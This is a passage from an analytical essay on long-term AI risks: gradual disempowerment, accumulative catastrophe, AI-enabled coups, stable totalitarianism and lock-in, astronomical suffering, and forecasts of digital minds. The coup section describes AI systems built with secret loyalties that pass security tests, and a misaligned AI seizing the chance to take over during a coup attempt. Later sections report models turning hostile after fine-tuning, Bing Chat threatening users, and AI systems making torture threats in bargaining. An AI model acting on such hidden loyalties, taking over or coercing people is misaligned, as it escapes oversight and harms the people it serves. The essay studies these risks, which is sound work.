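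Much depends on whether people act while their votes and property still give them some influence, and nobody knows how long that would be. One reader of *Gradual disempowerment* fairly asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and Duvenaud concedes that the research is at an early stage. Proposals include an index of how much agency people are losing, and forecasting with language models trained only on text from before a date such as 1950, so that researchers can check the predictions against later events.

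### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to disaster, the accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline. Ord uses the word "catastrophe" only for decisive events, which excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in sum.

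The disruptions include misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, discrimination and lost jobs, which people usually discuss as AI ethics issues. Fake news might erode trust in elections while automated hacking weakens banks and power grids. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed could then spread from one system to the next. If that is right, some people who think they disagree about AI are worried about the same process. Kasirzadeh mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were not as existentially serious as his own. On the accumulative view, enough of the harms that concern Gebru could together produce the kind of existential harm that concerns Hinton.

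Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe gradual processes. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas in Kulveit's it may run more smoothly than ever, but no longer for people's benefit.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. This seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh. Advanced chips depend on long supply chains and heavy investment, which a society close to collapse would struggle to maintain, so AI might stop improving before it had done enough damage to cause the collapse. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires the collapse to be permanent, but a fragile society might still be able to rebuild. Kulveit's process doesn't damage the economy it depends on, though a ban or a long war could still interrupt it.

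### Seizing power with AI

Nobody intends the result in either of those accounts, but a dictator would. At present, anyone who wants to seize a country needs help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a single person seize power without the cooperation of many others, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots that would pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use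 them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside experts audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, that several groups have access to the best models, and that governments buy the AI in critical systems from more than one supplier.

Research that makes AI more obedient could reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of a coup, which requires systems that obey the people in charge, unless the systems also refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. A coup attempt might also lead to an AI takeover by accident. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily have other people supervise it during the attempt, which gives a misaligned system a perfect opportunity. The commenter added that if the AI did hand power to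 the plotter afterwards, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

### Why tyrannies have ended

A coup becomes an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers can gain and keep control of all or nearly all of the world. The worst regimes of the twentieth century did neither. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live more normally after Mao's death. He asked whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

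Caplan's answer is that a regime lasts if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. But if the regime lets future leaders see how people live in freer countries, they may lose faith, and if it cuts them off, it falls behind its rivals. A world government would face neither problem. Caplan therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was movement towards world government.

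In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He quoted this figure in a post for Econlib (2008), where he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters might become the excuse for creating such a government, but also said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

A reader of the 2005 post objected that dictators often use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, and a world dictator would have none. That would matter much less to a ruler with a loyal robot army than to one who needed popular support.

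80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates the risk much lower than Caplan does, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the same problem, puts it below 1% in a highly simplified calculation. A large part of the difficulty is achieving world domination, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing, but the overview says AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare could soon change that. None of these estimates is based on much data, and Caplan made his long before anyone could see how AI would develop. His estimate is also for a regime that lasts a thousand years or more, although 80,000 Hours describes it as perpetual. That difference matters when judging whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe, because if people recovered after a thousand years of horrifying tyranny, they might still have billions of years ahead of them.

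### Could a regime last for millions of years?

The blogger Holden Karnofsky claimed that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a Cold Takes post, he called this one of the weakest parts of his case, because he had argued it loosely and had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, not a thorough technical report. Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a full report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022).

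Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe much the same arrangement as Forethought's later essay, in which AI systems enforce a fixed set of values and the regime checks them against stored originals. The founders could record those values as a detailed text or as a stored mind that could answer questions about them, and computers can copy such a record exactly and repair it if parts decay. Because the AI systems do not die, the regime would avoid the succession problem Caplan describes. If it also started out with most of the world's economic and military power, a revolt would have little chance. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim this would be feasible once AI can do everything that people can, but they don't say that anyone will choose to do it.

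The part about storage is sound. Suppose that nine sites each hold a copy of a file of a billion bits, and that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day. Every day the sites compare copies and restore each bit to the majority version. A bit goes wrong for good only if at least five of its nine copies flip on the same day, and the probability of that is about

126 × (10^-6)^5 ≈ 10^-28.

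Over a billion years, the chance of even one permanent error anywhere in the file is roughly one in 20 million.

But this works only because the errors are independent of each other, and a regime also faces dangers that could hit every copy at once. The original AI might have a flaw that shows up only in circumstances its makers never tested. The copies might fall out and fight. Hostile aliens might arrive. If c is the chance that something like this ends the regime in any one century, its chance of lasting n centuries is

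(1 − c)^n.

The regime has an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if c is no more than about 6.7%, and a million years only if c is below about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. Human institutions provide no evidence about risks that small.

The danger need not stay constant, though. A regime that spread to many star systems would be safe from most natural disasters, and it might find and fix its weaknesses over time. If c started at 5% and halved every century, the regime would have about a 90% chance of never ending from these causes. So the claim about millions of years depends on whether the risk keeps falling or settles at some low level, because even a very low constant risk would end the regime over such a period.

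The regime would also have to interpret its stored values. A constitution written before anyone had copied a human brain might not specify whether copies can vote. The regime could restart a founder's stored mind and ask, but a founder from the regime's first year would have to learn a great deal to understand its millionth. That learning might change the founder's views, which is the kind of drift that storing the mind was meant to prevent. If the regime forbade the learning, it would get worse answers.

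A thousand-year dictatorship seems quite plausible if somebody first dominates the world and can build AI that reliably keeps the values it starts with, but both conditions are demanding. A dictatorship lasting millions of years would also be possible, but the technical argument gives no good reason to think it likely.

### People who are content to have no say

People might not mind losing control. Ord also describes a "desired" dystopia, in which people want the world they have but are mistaken to want it. If AI ran everything in 2200, people could still be healthy, rich and fond of their lives. They could know that they had no power, and nine in ten could tell pollsters that they didn't want it back. Would something still have gone wrong?

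Human disempowerment may not be an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a catastrophe is existential if it destroys humanity's potential for desirable development, regardless of who controls that development. A superintelligent singleton that used its resources wisely, and gave weight to what people would want on reflection, might achieve more of that potential than people ever would. Most people alive today have almost no influence over humanity's future, and few of them think this ruins their lives.

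The poll is weak evidence, however. An AI that ran the schools, the news and most people's closest companions would have shaped what its subjects wanted, so their answers might only reflect its influence. People can also be content with a tiny part of what was possible. If the AI were using the rest of the universe for something worthless, this would be a flawed realization however happy everyone was, and they could not correct it. Some people also value self-government for its own sake, and they would think something important was missing even if the AI never made a mistake.

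This arrangement would be better if people had chosen it, provided they understood it, had a real alternative, and decided without being manipulated by the AI that stood to gain. In gradual disempowerment, nobody chooses the overall result, though it can look like such a choice because each company chooses to automate and each customer chooses the cheaper product. Anyone who refuses alone loses money.

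An irreversible handover is harder to justify, even after a fair vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the reason for letting him choose is his freedom, and the contract would end it. A permanent handover to AI would also bind the people who voted against it and everyone born afterwards.

If people who have handed power to AI can take it back in practice, they are not permanently disempowered, and their loss of power is not in itself an existential catastrophe. But after two centuries in which no human had run a power station or commanded an army, people might be unable to enforce a legal right to dismiss the AI.

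## Astronomical suffering: what it is and how it could arise

The future could hold enormous numbers of terrible lives. In extinction and disempowerment, by contrast, most of the loss consists of good lives that never happen. People who cannot take power back from an AI or a dictator also cannot stop either one from mistreating others.

### What counts as cosmically significant

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The amount must be significant relative to expected future suffering, and they exclude suffering that intelligent life from Earth could never influence. They object to using one term, existential risk, for both an empty future and a horrific one.

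This makes the threshold depend on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of 10^30 miserable lives and otherwise expects hardly any. The expected number is 10^28, so an event that created 10^25 miserable lives would add only a thousandth of that and might not count as an s-risk. A more optimistic forecaster would count the same event. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) proposed a fixed benchmark instead, which is severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. It gives the example of an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants an uploaded woman to work as a virtual butler, and speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. This would be an s-risk only if it happened to a vast number of victims.

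Some existential catastrophes involve no suffering on this scale. In Bostrom's example of a rich civilisation of unconscious machines, nearly all of humanity's potential is lost but nobody is left to suffer. An s-risk can also occur in a future that is good overall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk, but Althaus and Gloor give a counterexample, a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, yet the unhappy beings outnumber the people now alive by over a million billion to one. If happiness and suffering simply add up, this future has kept almost all of its potential, so it contains an s-risk but no existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would judge it differently.

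### Suffering as a by-product

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, agential s-risks are caused deliberately, and natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Baumann presents the paper's examples as informed guesses and warns that most of the danger could come from causes nobody has thought of yet.

The usual precedent for an incidental s-risk is factory farming. Chickens are kept in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, not because farmers want them to suffer. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) reports that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered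 for meat every year* puts the number at 83 billion for 2022. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts it at 87.9 billion for 2024, up 1.85% from the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

These totals include animals from small farms, but they leave out fish and the male chicks that the egg industry kills. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, or about 23 billion at any one time.

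Baumann's standard for an s-risk is suffering that exceeds today's by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming does not qualify. But it is good evidence that an industry can multiply suffering for decades without anyone wanting it to, even while human lives improve. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about slavery. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour and gave their victims no moral consideration, so the suffering did not stop them.

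Something similar could happen with digital minds if a civilisation, run by people or by AI, needed a huge amount of computation. Baumann notes that sufficiently advanced learning programs might be able to suffer, and that evolution's use of pain suggests penalties might make learning more efficient. Daniel imagines a superintelligent AI whose worker programs learn from something like pain, as a person learns not to touch a hot plate. By Bostrom's figures, one star could power 10^25 emulated brains. If one in a million of them suffered, there would be 10^19 suffering minds, over a billion times the present human population.

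But a penalty in a program is only a number. In a task of fixed length, adding the same amount to every reward can turn all the penalties into small rewards without changing the best strategy. So efficient learning may not require anything that feels bad, even if software can feel at all. DiGiovanni thinks much depends on how hard it is to design digital workers that suffer little. If it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default. If it is expensive, some owners will not bother. Others might not notice the problem because, as Daniel points out, the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate in language.

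Detailed simulations are another possible source. A civilisation that expected to meet aliens might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life to predict what they would be like. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel hunger, disease and injury as real animals do, and helping them would spoil the results. An AI might also simulate human minds to predict what people will do, and Baumann adds that people could put sentient characters into violent entertainment. It is unclear how much detailed simulation anyone would need. A rough model of an alien species might be good enough, just as weather forecasters do not need to model every molecule of air. The argument is strongest for questions that only a full simulation could answer.

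Humans could also spread suffering by taking nature to other planets. Settlers might make planets habitable and stock them with wildlife, or send microbes to distant planets and let animals evolve there. Most wild animals face predators, parasites and hunger, and each planet with wildlife might repeat roughly the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. DiGiovanni suspects that few future agents will have much reason to create biological life when digital minds are available. But people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not accept a digital substitute.

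### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Few people want others to suffer for no reason, but some of those who do might be unusually likely to gain power. DiGiovanni cites research finding that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. Someone who enjoys cruelty may therefore also be good at manipulating people and eager to rule them. If such a person ruled through obedient machines, there would be no human guards to refuse cruel orders, and if they also locked in the regime, the cruelty might never end.

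Retribution is a more common motive than sadism. Many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what is needed to deter or reform them, and feel this more strongly about groups they already hate. A human prisoner's suffering ends at death, but a digital prisoner does not age, and a vengeful regime could run as many copies as it liked.

An AI could also come to want suffering because of how people train it. In some competitions, an agent does better by hurting its rivals, even if doing so also harms the agent itself. DiGiovanni suggests that training could select for spite in this way, as evolution may have done in humans, or that an AI could learn vengefulness from human writing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* mentions that Microsoft's Bing Chat briefly threatened its users. In a paper that Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists among the group's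 2026 papers, Jan Betley and colleagues produced similar behavior by training language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as half of their answers were like this.

A model that writes something hostile in a chat does not necessarily have a lasting goal of hurting anyone, and the models in Betley's earlier experiments were inconsistent and sometimes well aligned. The results are still worrying because nobody had trained the models to be hostile. The research group's explanation is that a model learns whole characters from human writing, so training that brings out one trait may bring out others that usually go with it. The group would therefore prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious.

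### Threats and failed bargains

Suffering could also result from a conflict between AI systems even if none of them wants it. Suppose one AI cares about sentient minds and its rival does not. The rival can threaten to create minds and torture them unless it gets more territory. The threat is useless if the rival would never carry it out, so the rival might commit itself in advance, for instance by building a successor that has to carry out the threat. If the first AI has also committed itself never to give in, the minds are tortured and neither AI gets what it wanted.

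DiGiovanni's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how two capable negotiators could end up with incompatible demands. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, the successors are committed to demands that total 120%.

A simple model shows how often this might happen. Let each AI lock in a demand of either 60 or 40 out of 100. They get what they ask for unless both demand 60, in which case they fight and each suffers a loss of c. If each demands 60 with probability q, neither can gain by changing its odds when

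60(1 − q) − cq = 40, which gives q = 20 / (60 + c).

If c is 40, each AI demands 60 a fifth of the time, and they fight in 4% of cases. If c is 340, they fight in only 0.25% of cases. A more destructive war is therefore less likely, though never impossible. But c includes only the damage that the AI systems care about. If they fight using sentient software whose welfare matters to neither of them, its suffering doesn't deter them.

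DiGiovanni proposes remedies that would reduce the harm from a failed bargain without changing what either side demands. In one, an AI gives its successor a surrogate goal, something the successor cares about slightly more than what its maker values. A rival will then aim its threats at the surrogate goal, and carrying them out does less harm. In another, both sides agree to fight a simulated war and accept its result, which helps only if the simulated soldiers cannot suffer.

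DiGiovanni expects that AI systems clever enough to cause a catastrophe will probably think of such arrangements themselves. The worry is that they, or the people in charge of them, will first make crude commitments that rule these arrangements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval, and nobody could give that approval if a war had killed everyone. How likely such mistakes are depends largely on whether AI systems develop good judgment about bargaining before they can make binding threats.

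### Suffering that nobody relieves

Natural s-risks involve suffering that no one causes. Wild animals are the great majority of sentient beings on Earth, and many live short lives that end in starvation or predation. If animals like them exist on billions of other planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann calls this a risk, even though it may already be happening, because we might fail to do something about it.

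Future people might fail to help because they do not care, would rather spend their resources on their own civilisation, or fear making matters worse. Better forecasting should weaken that fear but would not change their priorities. Many people already feel no responsibility for the suffering of wild animals because humans did not cause it.

Baumann still finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others. Astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere, and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. Sending rescuers into space could backfire because, as DiGiovanni points out, a civilisation able to relieve suffering on other planets would also be able to cause much more of it. It seems safer to encourage concern for other creatures among people who will settle space anyway than to promote settlement for the creatures' sake.

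### Near misses

In writing about s-risks, a near miss is an attempt to align an AI that almost succeeds but causes terrible suffering because it falls slightly short. This is almost the opposite of the term's meaning in safety engineering, where a near miss is an incident that could easily have caused harm but did not.

Most possible AI goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI built only to make paperclips has no more reason to make people miserable than to make them happy. But an AI built to promote happiness and prevent suffering has to be able to recognise both, and an error in its goals could make it pursue suffering instead. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* illustrates this with a function V that ranks outcomes exactly as humanity would. An AI that maximizes V is very similar in design to one that maximizes −V, which would seek the worst possible outcome.

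OpenAI made an error of this kind in 2019, with nothing at stake. Ziegler and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue pieces of text in ways that people would rate highly. Its objective was, in essence,

r − βd,

where r is a score learned from human ratings, d measures how far the model has drifted from natural language, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because −(r − βd) rewards drift. But the bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, so the model in effect maximized −r − βd. It wrote fluent text that people would hate.

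The researchers had told their human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores. The model therefore soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They recommended giving every rater a way to stop the process, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

The bug did so much damage because the rest of the training process worked. The raters' instructions specified the worst kind of text, and the penalty kept the model fluent enough to write it. Bad data might have a similar effect without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject area flipped its preferences in seven others.

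None of this makes an inverted superintelligence likely. OpenAI's researchers found the problem as soon as they looked, and developers can have separate teams specify the goal and check that their versions match. A reversed goal would have to get past every test, perhaps because the AI hid it or because the error occurred later. Less dramatic errors might be harder to spot. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but slightly misunderstands happiness, and so creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in the sign-flip case, because the AI would not be aiming at suffering, but there would be no single wrong line of code to find.

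Arbital discusses a trick for making sign errors harmless. An AI's designers could tell it that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If a sign error reversed the AI's goals, it would then cover the universe with such papers instead of torturing anyone. But an AI whose goals were not reversed would have a reason to delete this rule from its successors, since no one would ever make those papers if the rule didn't exist.

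Arbital's preferred alternative is to avoid giving an early AI a full account of human values. The AI's trainers could label both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad", so that its goals would not single out the worst fates. A commenter objected that such an AI would have no preference between the two if it had to choose. Another doubted that anyone can teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they dislike. Current language models have already learned a great deal about suffering from the human writing they are trained on, so developers can at best keep that knowledge out of the models' goals.

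Tomasik concludes that more alignment research first increases the risk of near misses and then reduces it. Without any such research, near misses would hardly ever happen because nobody would be aiming AI at human values, and with perfect research they would not happen either. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, but nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

But this curve shows only one source of suffering. An indifferent AI may never aim to cause suffering, but Althaus and Gloor expect that it would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Tomasik accepts that it might simulate people in agony if that were useful, while an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might at least avoid torture. So the near-miss argument gives a reason to fear deliberate suffering more from an almost aligned AI than from an indifferent one, but it does not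 establish that the almost aligned AI would cause more suffering overall.

### Would solving alignment prevent it?

DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment (getting an AI to do what its designers or users intend) is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

The claim that alignment is not enough to prevent astronomical suffering holds up well. Most people who eat meat do not want animals to suffer, yet an AI that faithfully ran the meat industry for them would continue that suffering. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that aligning powerful AI with today's flawed values could make our moral blind spots permanent. There are already signs of one, as the Center for Reducing Suffering reports that AI governance systematically excludes animals' interests. A sadist could do more harm with an obedient AI than with one that ignored orders.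 Two perfectly obedient AI systems could still fight if their owners wanted incompatible things, especially if rival companies had trained them with different ideas of a fair deal.

Alignment could be defined as having good values, not just obeying. An AI that cared properly about every mind would not run a cruel economy, but it could still face threats from an AI that did not care, and people disagree about which values are good. Besides, companies are mainly trying to build AI that does what they and their customers want.

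Alignment is also not necessary to prevent astronomical suffering. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and fill the galaxy with unconscious machinery, which would be a disaster but would cause no suffering afterwards. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that always shuts down after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent suffering that lasted for millions of years. DiGiovanni hopes that developers can keep an AI from being spiteful or reckless in negotiations without aligning it completely. Arbital offers some support for this, since outcomes worse than death seem to make up a small part of what is possible, and one that designers can stay well away from.

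In practice, though, this second claim may not help much. Keeping spite out of an AI requires some control over its goals, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Betley's experiments also suggest that developers cannot easily adjust one trait without changing others. Removing the worst traits is probably easier than getting everything right, but it could depend on many of the same discoveries.

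DiGiovanni gives reasons for and against thinking that progress on alignment makes s-risks less likely, and concludes that such work is unlikely to be robustly positive, meaning good across the range of plausible assumptions. That standard is very demanding. By DiGiovanni's own account, even persuading people to care about more kinds of creatures could backfire, because people who valued digital minds might create more of them, some with miserable lives. Failing to meet the standard is therefore weak evidence that alignment research does harm.

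On balance, human control of advanced AI seems more likely to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering than to increase it, at least if that control does not put a cruel ruler in charge. An uncontrolled AI that did not care about minds would have no reason to avoid making them suffer, while people who kept control could notice a mistake and correct it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats superintelligent AI as both a possible cause of such risks and a possible cure. How much human control would help may depend on whether suffering makes digital workers cheaper. Most people would probably insist on preventing suffering if the workers were just as productive without it, but factory farming suggests that many might tolerate suffering that lowered costs.

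## How likely astronomical suffering is

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how likely an s-risk is. AI researchers' "p(doom)" figures are little help because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* explains, "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Forecasting platforms also tend to ask about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026. There is no well-known equivalent forecast for astronomical suffering. Among specialists, Althaus and Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the probability significant but hard to assess, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* acknowledges that nobody can calculate it precisely.

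So most of the case rests on argument, plus some forecasts about whether the preconditions will arise.

### The nearest thing to a number

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. The main reason is that a spacefaring civilisation could capture much more of a star's light than life on a planet, which uses only a tiny fraction. It could use that energy to run far more minds, so total suffering would rise unless suffering were extremely rare among them.

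It also matters who would settle space if nobody from Earth did. Tomasik supposes, for the sake of argument, that settlement guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens. He also supposes an even chance that human values lose control of the process, which would make it as bad as the alien kind. Counting alien settlement as 1, the expected suffering from Earth's settlement is

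(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

On these assumptions, going into space reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the same region is above 75%. Forethought guessed that this chance was about 50%.

A later list of Tomasik's beliefs on the website Reducing Suffering has 72% for nearly the same question, with a warning that most of the numbers are quick intuitive guesses. In a similar list, *My beliefs*, the philosopher Pablo Stafforini put the chance that colonising space would cause "net suffering" at 1%, compared with Tomasik's 71% at the time. But Stafforini took "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness, whereas Tomasik meant more suffering than there would otherwise have been. Stafforini's answer to Tomasik's question was 99%.

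None of these figures is the probability of an s-risk, because they are all conditional on people colonising space, and Tomasik's question counts any increase in suffering, however small. They also show how much an estimate can depend on the wording of the question. An optimist who is nearly certain that a settled galaxy would be wonderful overall can be just as certain that it would contain more suffering than the Earth does now.

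### The argument from many routes

The usual argument for taking s-risks seriously is that they could come about in many different ways, such as cruelty, cheap digital labour, simulations, failed threats or the spread of wildlife. Each may be very unlikely, but only one has to happen. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%.

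Althaus and Gloor add that people are bad at estimating the chance that at least one of several events will happen. They cite psychological research in which people judged this chance to be lower than the chance of one particular event in the set. One explanation is that people start from the small individual probabilities and don't adjust upwards enough.

The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. The Center for Reducing Suffering rightly argues that ruling out one route would not rule out all the others, since a proof that digital minds are impossible would not prevent the industrial exploitation of animals or authoritarian rule. But the routes still have a good deal in common. Nearly all of them require technology powerful enough to affect suffering on a cosmic scale and a vast number of minds that can suffer. Whoever is in charge also has to be hostile to those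 minds, indifferent to them, or so caught up in a conflict that their welfare comes second. And the situation usually has to last, because people might otherwise notice the problem and fix it.

How much does a shared condition matter? Suppose that all ten routes require the same condition, which has probability c, and that they are independent once it holds. If each route still has an overall chance of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is

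c × [1 − (1 − 0.001/c)^10].

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.65% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

A shared condition therefore makes little difference unless it is almost as unlikely as the routes themselves. Most experts think digital minds are far more likely than that to be capable of suffering, but lasting indifference or hostility might be unlikely enough to make a difference. Someone who thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that a powerful civilisation would permanently fail to care must put the total probability of the routes that depend on such a failure at no more than 0.1%, however many routes there are.

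An easier mistake is to estimate each route's probability as if the shared condition already held. A person asked about suffering digital workers may imagine a galaxy already full of them and say 0.1%. If the condition has a 10% chance of holding, ten such routes together come to about 0.1%, not 1%.

The inputs are also invented. Each route is a chain of events, and people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen, just as they underestimate the chance that at least one event in a list will. Digital labour would cause astronomical suffering only if a civilisation expands enormously, its digital workers can feel, their suffering makes them cheaper or goes unnoticed, and nobody intervenes. If each of these conditions had a 20% chance of being met given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%.

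Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) suggests that scenarios nobody has imagined may account for a significant share of the risk. That seems plausible, but it gives no basis for deciding how much to add to an estimate. The argument from many routes shows only that it is hard to be confident that the probability is as low as one in a billion. The probability could still be very small, but this is enough to answer people who compare s-risks to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an infinite reward for a small payment and the victim pays because the chance is not quite zero.

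### Will there be digital minds?

The forecasts are better on the second condition, a vast number of minds that can suffer. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and their own professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The respondents were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 AI research and policy specialists, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

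The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. For one existing by a given year, the medians were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

The respondents' most common reason for doubting that digital minds will arrive was that a catastrophe might come first. Extinction and astronomical suffering are therefore partly alternatives in these forecasts, and anyone who thinks humanity will probably survive should put the chance of digital minds higher than the respondents did.

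Respondents' median estimates for what the first digital mind would be were 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else, such as a system built on brain-like chips, and 20% for there never being one. (Medians need not add up to 100%.) Respondents thought brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience at all, giving them 88% compared with 70% for machine learning systems. They still expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind because companies are already investing so heavily in it. If they are right, the first digital minds may be unlike anything whose feelings people know how to recognise.

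The total welfare capacity of digital minds could grow very fast once the first one exists. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system built by 2040, and asked how soon all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. The main reason was that anyone able to train one such system would probably have enough spare computing power to run a great many copies at once. One argument in the responses was that if a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a trillion minds need only 10^27. If each mind instead needed 10^17, Bostrom's figure for a human brain, the same hardware would run ten billion.

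Respondents disagreed more than the medians show. A few expected the growth to take centuries, which raised the mean to about 89 years for a billion humans and almost 500 for a trillion, excluding those who answered "never".

Caviola and Saad also acknowledge selection bias. People who think digital minds are impossible, or a silly subject, rarely join research groups about them and may not answer a long survey. Differences within the sample may reflect this bias. The median chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. In a separate commentary, Caviola and Saad report that Saad puts the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at around 60%, well below the survey median.

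However, they mention a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median date given for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was also 2050. So the bias may not have distorted the dates much. A bigger worry is that experts in AI and philosophy have not yet settled what makes anything conscious.

### How many there could be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) avoids that problem by counting systems that look like minds, whether or not they feel anything. A system qualifies if it has several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence.

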